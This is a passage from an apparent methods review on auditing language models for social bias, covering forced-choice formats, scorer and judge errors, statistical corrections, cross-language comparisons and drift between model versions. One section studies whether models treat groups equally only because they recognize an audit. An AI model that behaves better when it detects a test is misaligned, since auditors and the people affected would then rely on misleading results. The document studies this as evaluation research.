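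Forced choices also revealed preferences unrelated to ethnicity. The models overwhelmingly chose the first candidate. They also tended to choose a résumé with the extra section over the same résumé without it, even when the section gave no hint of the applicant's background.

Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, but this evidence isn't enough to show that it is. They showed the models each pair in both orders, so the advantage of coming first should cancel out. If both candidates have the extra section, a preference for fuller résumés doesn't explain the ratio either. The models may have slightly preferred the Anglo candidates, or the particular activities in their résumés. Any such preference was probably weak, because when the models scored candidates separately, the average difference between groups was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

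Many models choose a neutral answer when they can. *Mind the Gap* (2026), a study of 24 models' general preferences, found that between 48.2% and 100% of answers were neutral when the options included "equal preference" and "depends". A forced-choice test may therefore show a preference where a model has none.

A model that gives a neutral answer can still have a preference. Marcuzzi and colleagues added "prefer not to answer" to the scenarios in which Llama 3.1 70B had favored women by 77 points. The model chose that option 92% of the time, but in the remaining answers it still favored women by 33 points. When the researchers removed the neutral option and told the model to answer at random, the gap was 72 points, whereas random choices would have produced a gap near zero.

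Some preferences also persist when the test allows ties. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) let models assign both speakers or neither to each option. Almost all the biases it measured remained significant, though smaller. Part of the reduction comes from the scoring formula, which divides the bias by the number of neutral answers plus one.

A neutral option can also make a less capable model look fairer. *Effects of Model Scale and Quantization on Social Bias and Abstention* (Paxton, Wuraola and Thakker, 2026) used BBQ to compare small models with compressed versions that store their numbers less precisely. Compression reduced the share of biased answers in 26 of 50 versions, but 20 of those 26 also answered "unknown" more often when the text contained the answer. In one version, the share of biased answers fell by 15 percentage points, while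 the share of wrong "unknown" answers rose by 16. When the "unknown" option was removed, answers that had been neutral became stereotyped or anti-stereotyped.

An audit that allows ties measures how often a model treats people differently when it could treat them the same, while one that forces a choice measures which group the model tends to favor when only one person can be chosen, as when an employer has a single opening. An auditor can run both and report the share of ties alongside the difference between groups.

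### Do models treat groups equally because they recognize a test?

Models may behave better when they recognize an audit, which would make the audit's results a poor guide to ordinary use. Lukk considers this a possible reason for the equal splits in transparent sets, but notes that equal treatment is also the correct response when only the names differ.

Vohra and Ravikiran compared two kinds of set to separate the effect of race from that of the sets' other features. In the first kind, the four applications differed only by race. In the second, the names all came from one group and the applications differed only in an irrelevant detail, such as a hobby. The models gave all four applicants the same rank in every set of both kinds, so the ties were not a special response to race. The instructions permitted equal ranks, and the applications were equally good.

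The researchers also showed the models the earlier requests and asked what their purpose had been. In their own words, the models described 89% of the transparent sets and 89% of the hobby sets as tests of fairness or bias. Every set with identical applications was therefore also easy to recognize as a test, so the experiment can't show whether the ties came from the identical applications or from the models recognizing the test.

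How often the models identified disguised sets as fairness tests depended on how the researchers asked. When a multiple-choice question included the option "a test of fairness or demographic bias", the models chose it for 70% of disguised sets. They also chose it for 74% of similar sets in which all the names came from the same group, so the option itself probably suggested the answer. Without the options, they described only 2% of disguised sets as fairness tests. If the 2% figure is right, recognition can't explain why the disguised rankings showed no significant differences. The figure may be too low, though, since a model could recognize a test without mentioning it.

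### Names and real decisions

These results don't establish that current models treat groups equally. Names are a weak cue, especially the ones Lukk selected, which people had rated as similar in competence and diligence. Using such names helps to isolate race, but it also excludes names that might trigger a negative judgment of competence, which may be one way discrimination works. An applicant's dialect, photograph or explicit statement about race could produce a different result.

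The tasks also differ from real use. Vohra and Ravikiran asked the models for only numbers and turned off reasoning where they could. In a small follow-up with reasoning on, the rating advantage for Black applicants nearly vanished in two models, but the researchers did not repeat the rankings. Reasoning widened the gaps in direct comparisons in the study by Marcuzzi and colleagues, so rankings made with reasoning might show differences that Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings did not.

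Morehouse, Swaroop and Pan (2025), in *Rethinking LLM Bias Probing Using Lessons from the Social Sciences*, suggest treating conflicting results as evidence about when a bias appears. A model may pair "surgeon" with John and "nurse" with Emily, yet give equally good résumés from men and women the same score. Both results can be correct, but the second is better evidence about résumé scoring. If an employer's system first scores applicants separately and then picks one from a shortlist, the auditor needs to test both steps, because a model that passes the first test may still favor one group when picking from the shortlist.

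## What if the scorer makes more mistakes on some groups?

Whatever format an auditor chooses, a scorer has to turn the model's answers into numbers, and it may make more mistakes on one group's answers than on another's. Suppose 10% of a model's answers about group A are harmful, and so are 10% of its answers about group B. A classifier catches 90% of the harmful answers for both groups, but it wrongly flags 2% of the harmless answers about group A and 7% of those about group B. The audit then reports:

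reported rate = true rate × catch rate + (1 − true rate) × false positive rate

Group A: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.02 = 10.8%

Group B: 0.10 × 0.90 + 0.90 × 0.07 = 15.3%

The model treats the groups alike, but the audit shows a gap of 4.5 percentage points. Collecting more answers only makes the false gap look more certain.

| Answers per group | Average reported gap | Standard error | Audits that find a significant gap |
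|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.5 points | 4.8 points | 16% |
| 1,000 | 4.5 points | 1.5 points | 85% |
| 10,000 | 4.5 points | 0.5 points | nearly all |

The same errors can hide a real gap. If 15.1% of the answers about group A and 10% of those about group B were harmful, the audit would report 15.3% for both.

If the scorer's error rates are the same for both groups, they can't create a gap, but they do shrink a real one:

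reported gap = true gap × (catch rate − false positive rate)

With a catch rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 7%, a true gap of 10 points appears as 8.3.

When harmful answers are rare, differences in the false positive rate cause most of the false gap between groups. If 10% of answers are harmful, a catch rate 3 points lower for one group reduces its measured harm rate by only 0.3 points. The catch rate matters more when the outcome is common. *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?* (2026) gives an example in which 65% of a new system's outputs are good. If the scorer is 3 points less likely to recognize good outputs from the new system than from the old one, a real improvement of 2 points looks like a decline of 0.25 points.

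The classifier in the example scores 95% of all answers correctly, so its overall accuracy would not reveal the problem. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) checked an automatic scorer separately in six experimental conditions. A second language model confirmed between 79% and 97% of the scorer's positive verdicts, depending on the condition. Each percentage is based on at most 34 verdicts, so some of the variation may be due to chance.

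### Typos that look like social bias

Misspellings can change a scorer's verdict. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) took 3,822 answers from Meta's Llama 3.1 8B to questions about two named people, such as which of two employees on a double shift lacked stamina. Four language models, including Llama 3.1 8B itself, acted as scorers, usually called judges. They decided whether each answer supported one of the two people or neither, and the researchers counted support for either person as biased.

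The researchers then added five kinds of noise to the answers: typos, informal spelling, missing punctuation and capitals, informal spelling with particles such as "lah" from other varieties of English, and a mixture of the first three. The table shows how verdicts changed when each word had a 30% chance of a typo, the level they consider closest to real user text.

| Judge | Neutral to biased | Biased to neutral | Ratio | Net rise in answers judged biased |
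|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 240 | 2 | 120 | 6.2 points |
| Qwen3 8B | 112 | 20 | 5.6 | 2.4 points |
| Gemma 4 12B | 31 | 9 | 3.4 | 0.6 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 30 | 24 | 1.3 | 0.2 points |

The ratio of 120 comes from the least stable judge and is so high partly because only two verdicts went the other way. For GPT-5.4, the difference could be due to chance. The 3,822 answers come from only 42 questions, but no single question accounts for the result. With the mixture of noise, Llama 3.1 8B's verdicts shifted toward "biased" on 41 of the 42 questions and were tied on the other.

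Typos create a gap between groups only if one group's text contains more of them. If two communities wrote equally biased posts but only one made this many typos, an audit using Llama 3.1 8B might report a false gap of about 6 points, while one using GPT-5.4 would be off by about 0.2. Noise can also distort comparisons between kinds of social bias. With the mixture of noise, the judges changed 10.2% of their neutral verdicts to biased on questions about religion, but only 3.7% on questions about age.

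Ryu and colleagues did not check whether the judges chose the stereotyped person, so the verdicts may have become less cautious without becoming more stereotyped. The noise also differs from real dialect, which has its own grammar. Ryu and colleagues cite earlier work that found toxicity classifiers flag African American English as offensive up to twice as often as other English.

### Sentences that name the group

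Stating a person's race in a template sentence can distort sentiment scores, even for the majority group. In *Template-Based Probes Are Imperfect Lenses for Counterfactual Bias Evaluation in LLMs*, Kohankhaki, Emerson and colleagues (2026) put the names of six racial groups into three sets of templates. They trained ten language models to classify the sentences as positive, neutral or negative. On one set, most models mistook positive or neutral sentences for negative ones more often than average when the sentences named White people. All ten were also less likely than average to err in the positive direction for these sentences. The other two sets gave broadly similar results, and in several models the errors for African Americans followed the same pattern.

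Kohankhaki and colleagues suspect the cause is markedness, the habit of mentioning a characteristic only when it differs from an assumed default. American writers often say "Black CEO" but seldom "White CEO", so a model trained on their text may process the second phrase as unusual. The researchers did not test this explanation, which would require training a language model from scratch on text that mentions race consistently.

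The models did score these sentences differently, so the result is not random error. But it is misleading as evidence of how a model treats White people in ordinary text, where their race usually goes unstated. The distortion can also hide social bias. If an odd phrase adds 3 points to the error rate for White people and hostility adds 3 points to the rate for Black people, the audit will show no gap.

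Kohankhaki and colleagues suggest comparing versions of the same sentence with and without a group label. If a classifier rates 5% of sentences about "a CEO" as negative and 8% of those about "a White CEO", the label accounts for the difference of 3 percentage points. The comparison isn't exact, because "a CEO" does not refer only to White people.

### Severe and lenient judges

Two judges' scores can correlate equally well with human scores and still be very different. *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) had 12 language models score 977 Brazilian practice essays on a scale from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human scores all fell between 0.47 and 0.56. But on average, Llama 3.3 70B scored the essays 30 points higher than people did, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored them 189 points lower. Correlation doesn't measure how harshly a judge scores, because subtracting the same amount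 from every score leaves it unchanged.

A correlation between a judge's scores and a human's also doesn't show whether the judge exaggerates differences. In *A Memorization Floor for LLM Refinement of Decompiled Code* (2026), a judge ranked samples of computer code much as a human rater did, but the gap between two kinds of code was 2.8 times larger in the judge's scores than in the human's. That comparison involved only one person and 20 pairs, and the person's scores may have been the inaccurate ones.

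A judge that is equally severe on two groups doesn't change the gap between their average scores, but it can change the gap between their pass rates. Suppose essays from two groups truly average 700 and 650, each with a standard deviation of 100, and the pass mark is 600. Then 84% and 69% should pass, a gap of 15 points. A judge that scores every essay 100 points too high passes 98% and 93%, which shrinks the gap to 4 points. A judge that scores every essay 100 points too low passes 50% and 31%, which widens the gap to 19 points.

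How severely a judge scores may also depend on the quality of the writing. On two of four sets of English essays, Sunkavalli found that judges marked strong essays down more than weak ones, which would make a real gap between groups look smaller. The pattern was absent on the third set and reversed on the fourth.

The rating scale can shift scores too. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) asked ten language models to rate the toxicity of 521 sentences, using four scales and three levels of detail in the instructions. After converting every rating to a scale from 1 to 7, they found that changing only the original scale could move a judge's average by up to 0.93 points. Most of this came from the scale from −3 to 3, on which judges overrated toxicity by 0.31 points on average. Vaugrante and Hagendorff think judges read 0 as "neutral". A harmless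 sentence rated 0 instead of −3 converts to 4 instead of 1.

Without that scale, the choice made an average difference of only 0.07 points. Vaugrante and Hagendorff did not compare social groups, so their results show how much scores can shift, but not how much a gap between groups would. *Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) found that all seven judges it tested were sensitive to reversing the numbers attached to the same descriptions.

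### Ceilings and floors

Scores that pile up at either end of a rating scale can make a fair judge look biased. Suppose an auditor uses a scale from 1 to 5 to test whether a judge rewards politeness equally in letters about two groups. Letters about group A average 3.0, and adding polite phrases raises them to 4.0. Letters about group B average 4.6 without them. The same improvement would take these letters to 5.6, but the scale stops at 5. The measured gains are 1.0 and 0.4, so the judge seems to reward politeness less for group B. This ceiling effect can also hide a real difference, because letters that deserve 5.2 and 5.8 would both get a 5.

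The bottom of the scale can have the same effect. *CoMPASS* (2026) tests whether language models encourage users to form one-sided attachments to them, and compares risky conversations with ordinary ones. Its two judges ranked the models almost identically, but the second rarely gave a 0, so ordinary conversations averaged 1.21 instead of 0.29. The measured effects were smaller under the second judge, and negative for the Claude models.

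An auditor can compare how many of each group's scores lie at the ends of the scale, then repeat the analysis on cases away from the ends. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) did this after finding that prior scores pulled judges' ratings down. Ratings near 5 have little room to rise, which might have produced the result. But ratings for cases with averages from 3.0 to 4.5 still fell by 0.23 points, so the limit at 5 could not fully explain it.

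Another option is a Tobit regression, which treats a 5 as "5 or more" and estimates what the scores would have been without the limit. In one of two experiments in *The As-If Machine* (2026), personalized AI scenarios raised the share of people choosing the top of an attitude scale by 7 to 11 percentage points, and the Tobit estimates were larger than the ordinary ones. The method assumes the hidden scores follow a bell curve. It also makes little sense if 5 means "nothing harmful at all", because no answer can be better than that.

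Percentages have the same problem. Doubling the odds of a "yes" raises a rate of 50% to 67%, but a rate of 90% only to 95%. For outcomes with limits, Lee and Lee (2025), in *Difference in Differences, Ratio in Ratios, and Ratio in Odds Ratios*, recommend models suited to the type of outcome, such as logistic regression, which compares odds. For ratings, Yamauchi (2020), in *Difference-in-Differences for Ordinal Outcomes*, points out that the difference between two ordered categories is not well defined. The step from 2 to 3 may not equal the step from 4 to 5, so a claim that a judge rewards one group more than another may depend on how far apart the auditor assumes the categories are.

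### Correcting with known error rates

If the auditor knows the scorer's error rates, the Rogan-Gladen formula recovers the true rate. Epidemiologists use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

true rate = (reported rate − false positive rate) ÷ (catch rate − false positive rate)

Group A: (10.8 − 2) ÷ (90 − 2) = 10%

Group B: (15.3 − 7) ÷ (90 − 7) = 10%

The false gap disappears only because the correction uses each group's own error rates. An auditor who used the average false positive rate of 4.5% for both groups would get 7.4% and 12.6%, a gap of 5.3 points, which is larger than the original false gap.

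The auditor has to estimate the error rates from answers that people have checked, and this adds uncertainty. Let r be the reported rate from n answers, p the corrected rate, c the catch rate and f the false positive rate. If people have checked h harmful and m harmless answers, then for each group:

squared standard error = [r(1 − r) ÷ n + p² × c(1 − c) ÷ h + (1 − p)² × f(1 − f) ÷ m] ÷ (c − f)²

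With 10,000 scored answers and 200 checked answers per group, the corrected gap has a standard error of 2.6 points, compared with 0.5 before the correction. Nearly all of the uncertainty comes from the checked answers, so checking 2,000 per group would reduce the standard error to 1.0.

The correction can fail in other ways. If the scorer barely distinguishes harmful from harmless answers, c − f is close to zero and dividing by it magnifies every error. The formula can even give a negative rate. Error rates from one kind of text may not apply to another, as the study of typos suggests. They may also stop applying when the judge is replaced, since *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) found that a new judge can differ from the old one in which answers it prefers as well as in how severe it is.

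### Checking a sample from each group

An auditor can also correct each group's score directly, without estimating separate error rates. People label a random sample of the answers for each group, and the auditor adds the average difference between their labels and the scorer's:

corrected score = scorer's average on all answers + average of (human label − scorer's label) in the sample

Suppose people find 20 harmful answers in a sample of 200 for each group, while the classifier flags 22 for group A and 31 for group B. The corrections are −1.0 and −5.5 percentage points, which bring both reported rates to 9.8%. The formula works for ratings as well as for yes-or-no labels. *Large Language Models* (Ludwig, Mullainathan and Rambachan, 2025) proposes a small validation sample for studies that use language models to measure text.

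With 10,000 scored answers per group, the corrected gap has a standard error of 2.3 points. With the human labels alone, the standard error would be 3.0 points, and people would have to label about 350 answers per group to match the combined method. *Towards Provably Unbiased LLM Judges via Bias-Bounded Evaluation* (2026) cites a result showing that if a judge is only as accurate as the model it scores, corrections of this kind can at best halve the number of human labels needed.

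The sample of answers that people check has to be random within each group. If they check only the answers that the classifier flagged, they will find its false alarms but not the harmful answers it missed. If the labeled answers differ from those in actual use, the auditor also has to allow for that difference. *Doubly-Robust LLM-as-a-Judge* aims to do this.

For a severe judge, the same idea means subtracting its average offset. Sunkavalli tested this on the Brazilian essays with a pass mark of 600. Measured against the human scores, one judge, Amazon's Nova Lite, wrongly failed 56% of all the essays. After calibration on 100 human-scored essays, this fell to 10%, but the judge now wrongly passed another 16%. A single offset corrects the judge's average score but not its errors on particular essays. Correcting severity that differs by group requires a separate offset for each group.

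### Using several scorers

Averaging several judges reduces the errors peculiar to each but not the errors they share:

typical error in the gap = √(shared error² + variance of individual errors ÷ number of judges)

Suppose all the judges share an error of 3 points in their estimates of the gap between groups, and each judge also has its own independent error with a standard deviation of 3 points. A single judge is then typically off by 4.2 points, the average of three judges by 3.5, and the average of ten by 3.1.

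Panels help in practice. In Vaugrante and Hagendorff's study, averaging three models' toxicity scores reduced their deviation from human ratings by 35%. Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026), in *Same Text, Different Numbers*, had seven models score 1,946 company earnings calls on 13 measures. The seven-model average reached a reliability of 0.80 on ten measures for ranking the calls, but on only five for the level of the scores. The ranking result is more relevant to a gap between groups, because an error that shifts every score by the same amount doesn't change the gap.

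But judges often err in the same direction. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026), five judges scored seven sets of text, and 31 of their 35 average scores were lower than the reference labels. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) found that judges' ratings of wordiness correlated at 0.87 with text length, compared with 0.44 for human ratings. A panel of such judges would agree with one another and still penalize a group whose answers were longer.

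A many-facet Rasch model estimates each judge's severity and removes it. *Accounting for Bias Enables Sustainable LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives a version that amounts to:

log-odds of score k over score k − 1 = quality − item difficulty − judge's severity − threshold for k

The thresholds need not be equally spaced, so steps on the scale can differ in size. An auditor can add a term to the statistical model for each combination of judge and group. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates such terms for language models that rate hate speech, along with terms for particular questions. In 30 of its 90 combinations of language model and question, the language model's severity differed significantly from its general severity.

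These terms show only whether a judge treats a group differently from the other judges or from a human baseline. If every rater is equally harsh on group B, the Rasch model will attribute the low scores to group B's answers.

### When the human labels are slanted

All of these corrections treat some set of human labels as the truth. Suppose the human reviewers catch every harmful answer but also mark 5% of the harmless answers about group B as harmful. They will report that 10% of the answers about group A and 14.5% of those about group B are harmful. The "corrected" gap is again 4.5 points, and the auditor will think human reviewers have confirmed it.

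Ryu and colleagues cite evidence that human toxicity labels are related to features of African American English, so a classifier may agree with people because it has learned the same bias. Labels can also reflect how a text looks. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a predictor that used only surface form, and it matched 67.4% of the human votes in MT-Bench, a test of chatbot answers. This doesn't prove that appearance influenced the voters, because better answers may also be longer or better organized.

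Chen and colleagues propose two requirements for a valid judge: its verdict should stay the same after an edit that preserves the quality being measured, and should change after a small edit that alters that quality. An auditor can test human labelers against both requirements, as well as language models. To test the first, the auditor swaps only the group's name in a finished answer and has different people label the two versions. If a harmless answer about scheduling a meeting gets more "harmful" labels under one name, the labels are slanted. To test the second, the auditor adds a clearly harmful sentence to answers about each group and compares how often the labelers notice it.

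The name swap needs no reference labels, but it works only where the name should make no difference. For example, "She should stay at home with the children" may express a stereotype that the same sentence with "He" would not. Dialect is harder to test, because translating a sentence into another dialect can change its tone or meaning as well as the speaker's apparent group.

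## When is a difference between models, languages or dates real?

A developer may compare a new model's bias score with its predecessor's, and an auditor may compare a model's scores in English and Hindi. Subtracting one noisy score from another usually gives a result that is less reliable than either. The random errors in both scores add to the noise in the difference, while any true variation that the scores share cancels out. Mohiyeddini (2026), in *Piecewise latent growth modeling as the methodological standard for evaluation research*, gives the formula, which applies to two scores with equal variances:

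reliability of difference = (reliability of A + reliability of B − 2 × correlation) ÷ (2 − 2 × correlation)

Suppose an auditor scores a set of models in January and again in June. Both sets of scores have a reliability of 0.8, and they correlate at 0.6. The reliability of the change is (0.8 + 0.8 − 1.2) ÷ (2 − 1.2) = 0.5, so half the variation in measured change is noise. With a correlation of 0.75, the reliability would be only 0.2. A benchmark that ranks models in nearly the same order every time can still be unreliable for measuring which of them improved. *The reliability paradox* describes the same problem in psychology, where subtracting a baseline removes differences between people and makes error a larger share of the remaining variation.

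The reliability of a change measures how well the data can show which models changed more than others, so it can be low even when scores have changed. *Beyond classical metrics* points out that the coefficient is also close to zero, or undefined, when everyone changes by the same amount. If ten models' true scores all fall by 5 points and the average change has a standard error of 1 point, the drop is five standard errors from zero, but the reliability of the change is zero.

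The formula also assumes that the errors in the two scores are unrelated. When two models answer the same items, some of the error cancels in the difference between their scores, as it does when every group has the same résumés. Suppose each score has a standard error of 2 points, all of it from the choice of items. If the models answer separate items, the difference has a standard error of 2.8 points. If they answer the same items and their scores have a correlation of 0.5 across items, the standard error falls to 2.0 points.

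### Does the test measure the same thing both times?

A test has measurement invariance if two models with the same true level of bias would get the same score on average, whatever the language or date. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method*, a study of a health questionnaire, describes three levels that psychologists check:

- **Configural:** the same items reflect the same trait in every group.
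- **Metric:** each item reflects the trait equally strongly in every group.
- **Scalar:** people with the same level of the trait give the same average answer to each item, whatever their group.

Comparing averages requires the scalar level of measurement invariance. If a translation replaces "bossy" with a harsher word, models may choose that word less often to describe women, even when they associate women with bossiness just as strongly in both languages.

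An auditor with enough models can look for the items responsible for a difference between languages. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026), in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, gave about 100 models translated tests of mathematics and general knowledge. Across 11 languages, the difficulty rank of a mathematics item had an average standard deviation of 48.5 places out of 250. Random ranks would give about 70, so difficulty carried over only partly between languages. They put the languages on a common scale using the quarter of items with the steadiest difficulty rankings, then tested whether each other item was harder or easier in a language than that language's overall difficulty would explain. They traced much of the instability to particular items.

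This method cannot detect a translation that weakens every stereotype by the same amount. No item stands out, so the results look the same as those from a less biased model.

Invariance can also fail between models. *Position* (2025) argues that nobody can assume it for a shared benchmark when developers have fine-tuned their models on different data. For example, training a model on questions like BBQ's may lower its BBQ score without changing how it treats job applicants.

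The scorer may also behave differently in each language. *Lower-Resource, Higher Scores* (2026) found that every automatic scorer it tested gave significantly different average scores across languages. In *Cross-Lingual Stability of LLM Judges Under Controlled Generation*, Chung and Freienthal (2026) generated customer-support dialogues in Estonian, Finnish and Hungarian with identical settings, and attributed inconsistent model rankings to the judges. But identical settings can still produce dialogues of different quality, so some of the inconsistency may be real.

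Changing the language can change which of two models appears more extreme. Levy Yeyati, Ciappa and Onofri (2026), in *Language Non-Invariance in the Ideological Evaluation of Large Language Models*, gave five models a political questionnaire in English, Spanish and French. Four or five of the ten pairs of models switched order between English and another language, depending on the language and the political axis. If the two rankings were unrelated, five pairs would switch on average. Some models were nearly tied, though, and five models is a small sample.

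The differences between languages persisted when Levy Yeyati and colleagues used new translations, though the size and sometimes the direction of particular shifts depended on the wording and the questionnaire. But they also cite a study of five Western European languages that found very few significant differences.

### Ten models in eight languages

*Lost in Translation* offers a method for checking whether a difference between languages exceeds the noise. Its author, Harsh Kumar, tested ten open models on 362 English items: 200 from StereoSet, 125 from BBQ and 37 new ones. Google Translate converted them into seven other languages. Each item has a stereotyped and an anti-stereotyped continuation, and the score compares how probable the model finds them:

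score = P(stereotyped) ÷ (P(stereotyped) + P(anti-stereotyped))

P is the geometric mean of the probabilities the model gives to the words, or pieces of words, in the continuation. A score of 0.5 is neutral. If P is 0.30 for the stereotype and 0.26 for the anti-stereotype, the score is 0.536, the average in English. The calculation gives the same result every time and needs no judge, so random answers and a judge's mistakes can't affect the score.

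The first step is to pair each translated item with its English original and subtract one score from the other, so that differences between items cancel.

The noise floor is the gap that appears when the language stays the same. Kumar reworded the English items by machine-translating them into German, Finnish or Japanese and back, and had Claude rewrite 100 of them. A machine rewording typically moved a model's average score by 0.008. The limited number of items explains most of this. Score changes on single items had a standard deviation of about 0.20, so the average of 360 purely random changes would typically be about 0.008 from zero. The floor also depends on how much the rewording alters the text. It was 0.002 for translation through German, which often returned the original sentence, and 0.010 for Japanese.

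The third step is a sign-flip permutation test. If the language made no difference, each item's score would be as likely to rise as to fall. The test randomly flips the signs of the changes 20,000 times and counts how often the resulting average is at least as far from zero as the observed average. Suppose five items change by −0.3, −0.2, −0.2, −0.1 and +0.1, which gives an average of −0.14. Six of the 32 possible combinations of signs give an average at least that far from zero, so the p-value is 6 ÷ 32 = 0.19.

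Kumar added shifts of known size to the reworded English scores. The test detected a shift of 0.04 in 70% of runs and gave no false positives in 34,800 tests of unaltered scores. Most of the real drops were smaller than 0.04, so the test will have missed some, and the measured sizes of those it found are probably too large. Reliably detecting a drop of 0.02 would take about 850 items per language. In a separate check, a sentence asserting that stereotypes are true raised the English scores of all ten models, by 0.013 on average, but the test detected the increase in only four.

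All 70 combinations of model and language scored below English, and 28 of the drops remained significant after a Benjamini-Hochberg correction. None of the 30 comparisons between original and reworded English was significant.

These 70 results are not independent, because all the models read the same translations. Two models' changes on the same item had an average correlation of 0.38 to 0.50, depending on the language. With correlations that high, ten models provide about as much information about a language as two independent ones. Kumar therefore averaged each item's change over the ten models, subtracted the change caused by rewording, and ran the test across items.

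| Language | Average drop | Models with a significant drop | Drop beyond rewording | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 0.007 | 0 of 10 | 0.006 | −0.009 to 0.021 |
| French | 0.017 | 1 of 10 | 0.016 | 0.000 to 0.032 |
| Chinese | 0.019 | 3 of 10 | 0.018 | 0.001 to 0.036 |
| Arabic | 0.020 | 5 of 10 | 0.018 | 0.003 to 0.034 |
| Korean | 0.026 | 5 of 10 | 0.025 | 0.008 to 0.041 |
| Swahili | 0.029 | 6 of 10 | 0.028 | 0.010 to 0.046 |
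| Hindi | 0.030 | 8 of 10 | 0.029 | 0.015 to 0.043 |

The drops for Hindi, Korean and Swahili are clear, and those for French, Chinese and Arabic are borderline. Scores for Spanish cannot be distinguished from those for reworded English, although a drop of up to about 0.02 is possible.

Bad translations explain some of this. In some BBQ items, for example, the name "Ebony" was translated as the word for the wood. Claude judged that 69% of the translations fully preserved the contrast between the two continuations. With only those translations, the overall drop beyond rewording barely changed, from 0.020 to 0.018. The evidence is strongest for Hindi, whose drop remained clear. Swahili's drop fell to 0.015 and Korean's to 0.022, and neither was still significant.

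### Why a lower score may not mean less bias

A real drop in the average score could mean that the models are less drawn to stereotypes in Hindi. Their preferences could also be just as strong but go in opposite directions on different items, so that they cancel out in the average. Suppose a model scores 0.7 and 0.6 on two items in English, and 0.8 and 0.2 on the same items in Hindi. The average falls from 0.65 to a neutral 0.5, even though the model's preferences are stronger in Hindi.

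Kumar's item-level results resemble this example. Scores on English items correlated at 0.48 with scores on their reworded versions, but at only 0.23 with scores on their translations, or 0.27 when the translations were faithful. The average distance from neutral hardly shrank. It was 0.12 in English and between 0.11 and 0.16 in six of the other languages. It was 0.08 in Hindi, but Hindi's longer sentences dilute the effect of a single word. On a version of the score without this dilution, Hindi was as far from neutral as English.

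Noise alone is unlikely to explain the weak correlation. If English and translated scores both had a reliability of 0.48, the attenuation formula would give a true correlation of 0.23 ÷ 0.48, or about 0.48. Translated scores may well be more reliable than that. When another model reworded items within Hindi and within Spanish, the old and new scores correlated at 0.84 and 0.82, though the rewording left much of the text unchanged.

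The choice of items could by itself produce a drop in the bias score after translation. The benchmarks contain stereotypes that their writers knew in English, so the English average starts above 0.5. Items on which the models had no preference in English stayed close to 0.5 after translation. If preferences carry over only weakly between languages, the average will move toward 0.5 in any other language. A benchmark built from stereotypes common in Hindi might make the models look less biased in English than in Hindi.

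On BBQ questions with missing information, the models ranked the correct answer, "unknown", above both groups on 4% of English items and on 6% to 21% of items in the other languages. This result does point toward fairer answers in the other languages, but Kumar's score leaves out "unknown", so it can't be used to measure this difference. The score is also based on the probability a model assigns to sentences, so it doesn't show what a chatbot would tell a Hindi-speaking user.

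Simple coding mistakes can also hide a real difference. In one release of StereoSet, the label 0 marks the anti-stereotype, which is easy to misread as the stereotype. When Kumar deliberately mislabeled the StereoSet and BBQ answers, the English average fell to 0.49 and none of the drops was significant.

### The same model name a year later

Under New York City's hiring law, an employer can rely on a bias audit for up to a year. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested whether an audit stays accurate that long. Language models acted as investors. They read a startup pitch and a founder profile, then decided whether to invest and how much. The profiles differed only in the founder's name, gender and university. Each model judged each of the 216 profiles 25 times per pitch. Facchini ran the audit in September 2025, September 2026 and October 2026, making 248,400 calls in total.

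Of the first four models, only OpenAI's GPT-4.1 was still available a year later under the same dated name. Facchini sent it the same prompts and compared nine effects, such as the advantage of an elite university. In a joint test, the effects differed from those a year earlier (p = 0.005). The advantage of an elite university fell from 0.47 to 0.37 standard deviations, and that of French names over White American names fell from 0.30 to zero.

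None of the nine changes was individually significant when Facchini treated names as the unit of analysis and corrected for multiple tests. For French names, the p-value was 0.015 before correction and 0.13 after it. With single calls as the unit, the corrected p-value was below 0.001. Both rounds used the same names, so the call-level result is good evidence that the answers about these particular founders changed, provided the calls within a round were independent. It is weaker evidence about French founders in general, because only six names represent them. The joint test's p-value may also be too small, because it relies on cluster-robust standard errors from 36 names.

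The preference for elite universities appeared in all 16 runs, which covered models from five companies and later versions of those models. Facchini calls this a bias but does not claim that it is unfair, since education is not a protected attribute and may predict success. Advantages for female founders also appeared in all 16 runs.

The successor models also preferred founders from elite universities, but the size or form of the preference changed. DeepSeek's old model funded these founders 7 percentage points more often than other founders, and its new model funded them 33 points more often. Among funded founders, the difference in funding between the two groups fell from €30,435 to €9,403. An auditor who checked only these amounts would have reported an improvement.

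For Mistral, whether the advantage grew or shrank depended on the units. It rose from 0.23 to 0.51 standard deviations but fell from €24,084 to €19,691. The standardized figure rose because the euro difference is divided by the standard deviation of the amounts, which was much smaller for the new model.

Facchini measured these successors a year after the originals, so the effect of a new model cannot be separated from anything else that changed in that time. The exception is OpenAI, whose old and new models ran on the same day. Their overall patterns differed, but the difference in the elite-university advantage was not significant after correction.

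The October round gives a rough idea of how much a model's results vary over five weeks. GPT-4.1's elite-university advantage hardly changed, from 0.37 to 0.38. Claude Fable 5.1's rose from 0.71 to 0.88, more than GPT-4.1's had changed in a year, and GPT-5.6 Sol's fell from 0.34 to 0.17. GPT-5.6 Sol's had risen from 0.27 to 0.42 between the first and second halves of its September run. With one repeat per model, Facchini could not estimate the normal variation between runs or say whether Claude Fable 5.1's change was real.

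### Identical requests, different answers

Some of this variation may come from the way companies serve their models. Zhu and Zhang (2026), in *Clean Engineering, Unstable Measurement*, planned to use a language model to judge partly finished arithmetic solutions. To check whether its judgments were repeatable, they sent 100 requests, each asking for a ranking of ten solutions, to a shared endpoint (an online service through which many customers use the same model). They sent the same requests again at least a day later. Only 78 of the rankings were identical, below the minimum of 99 they had set in advance.

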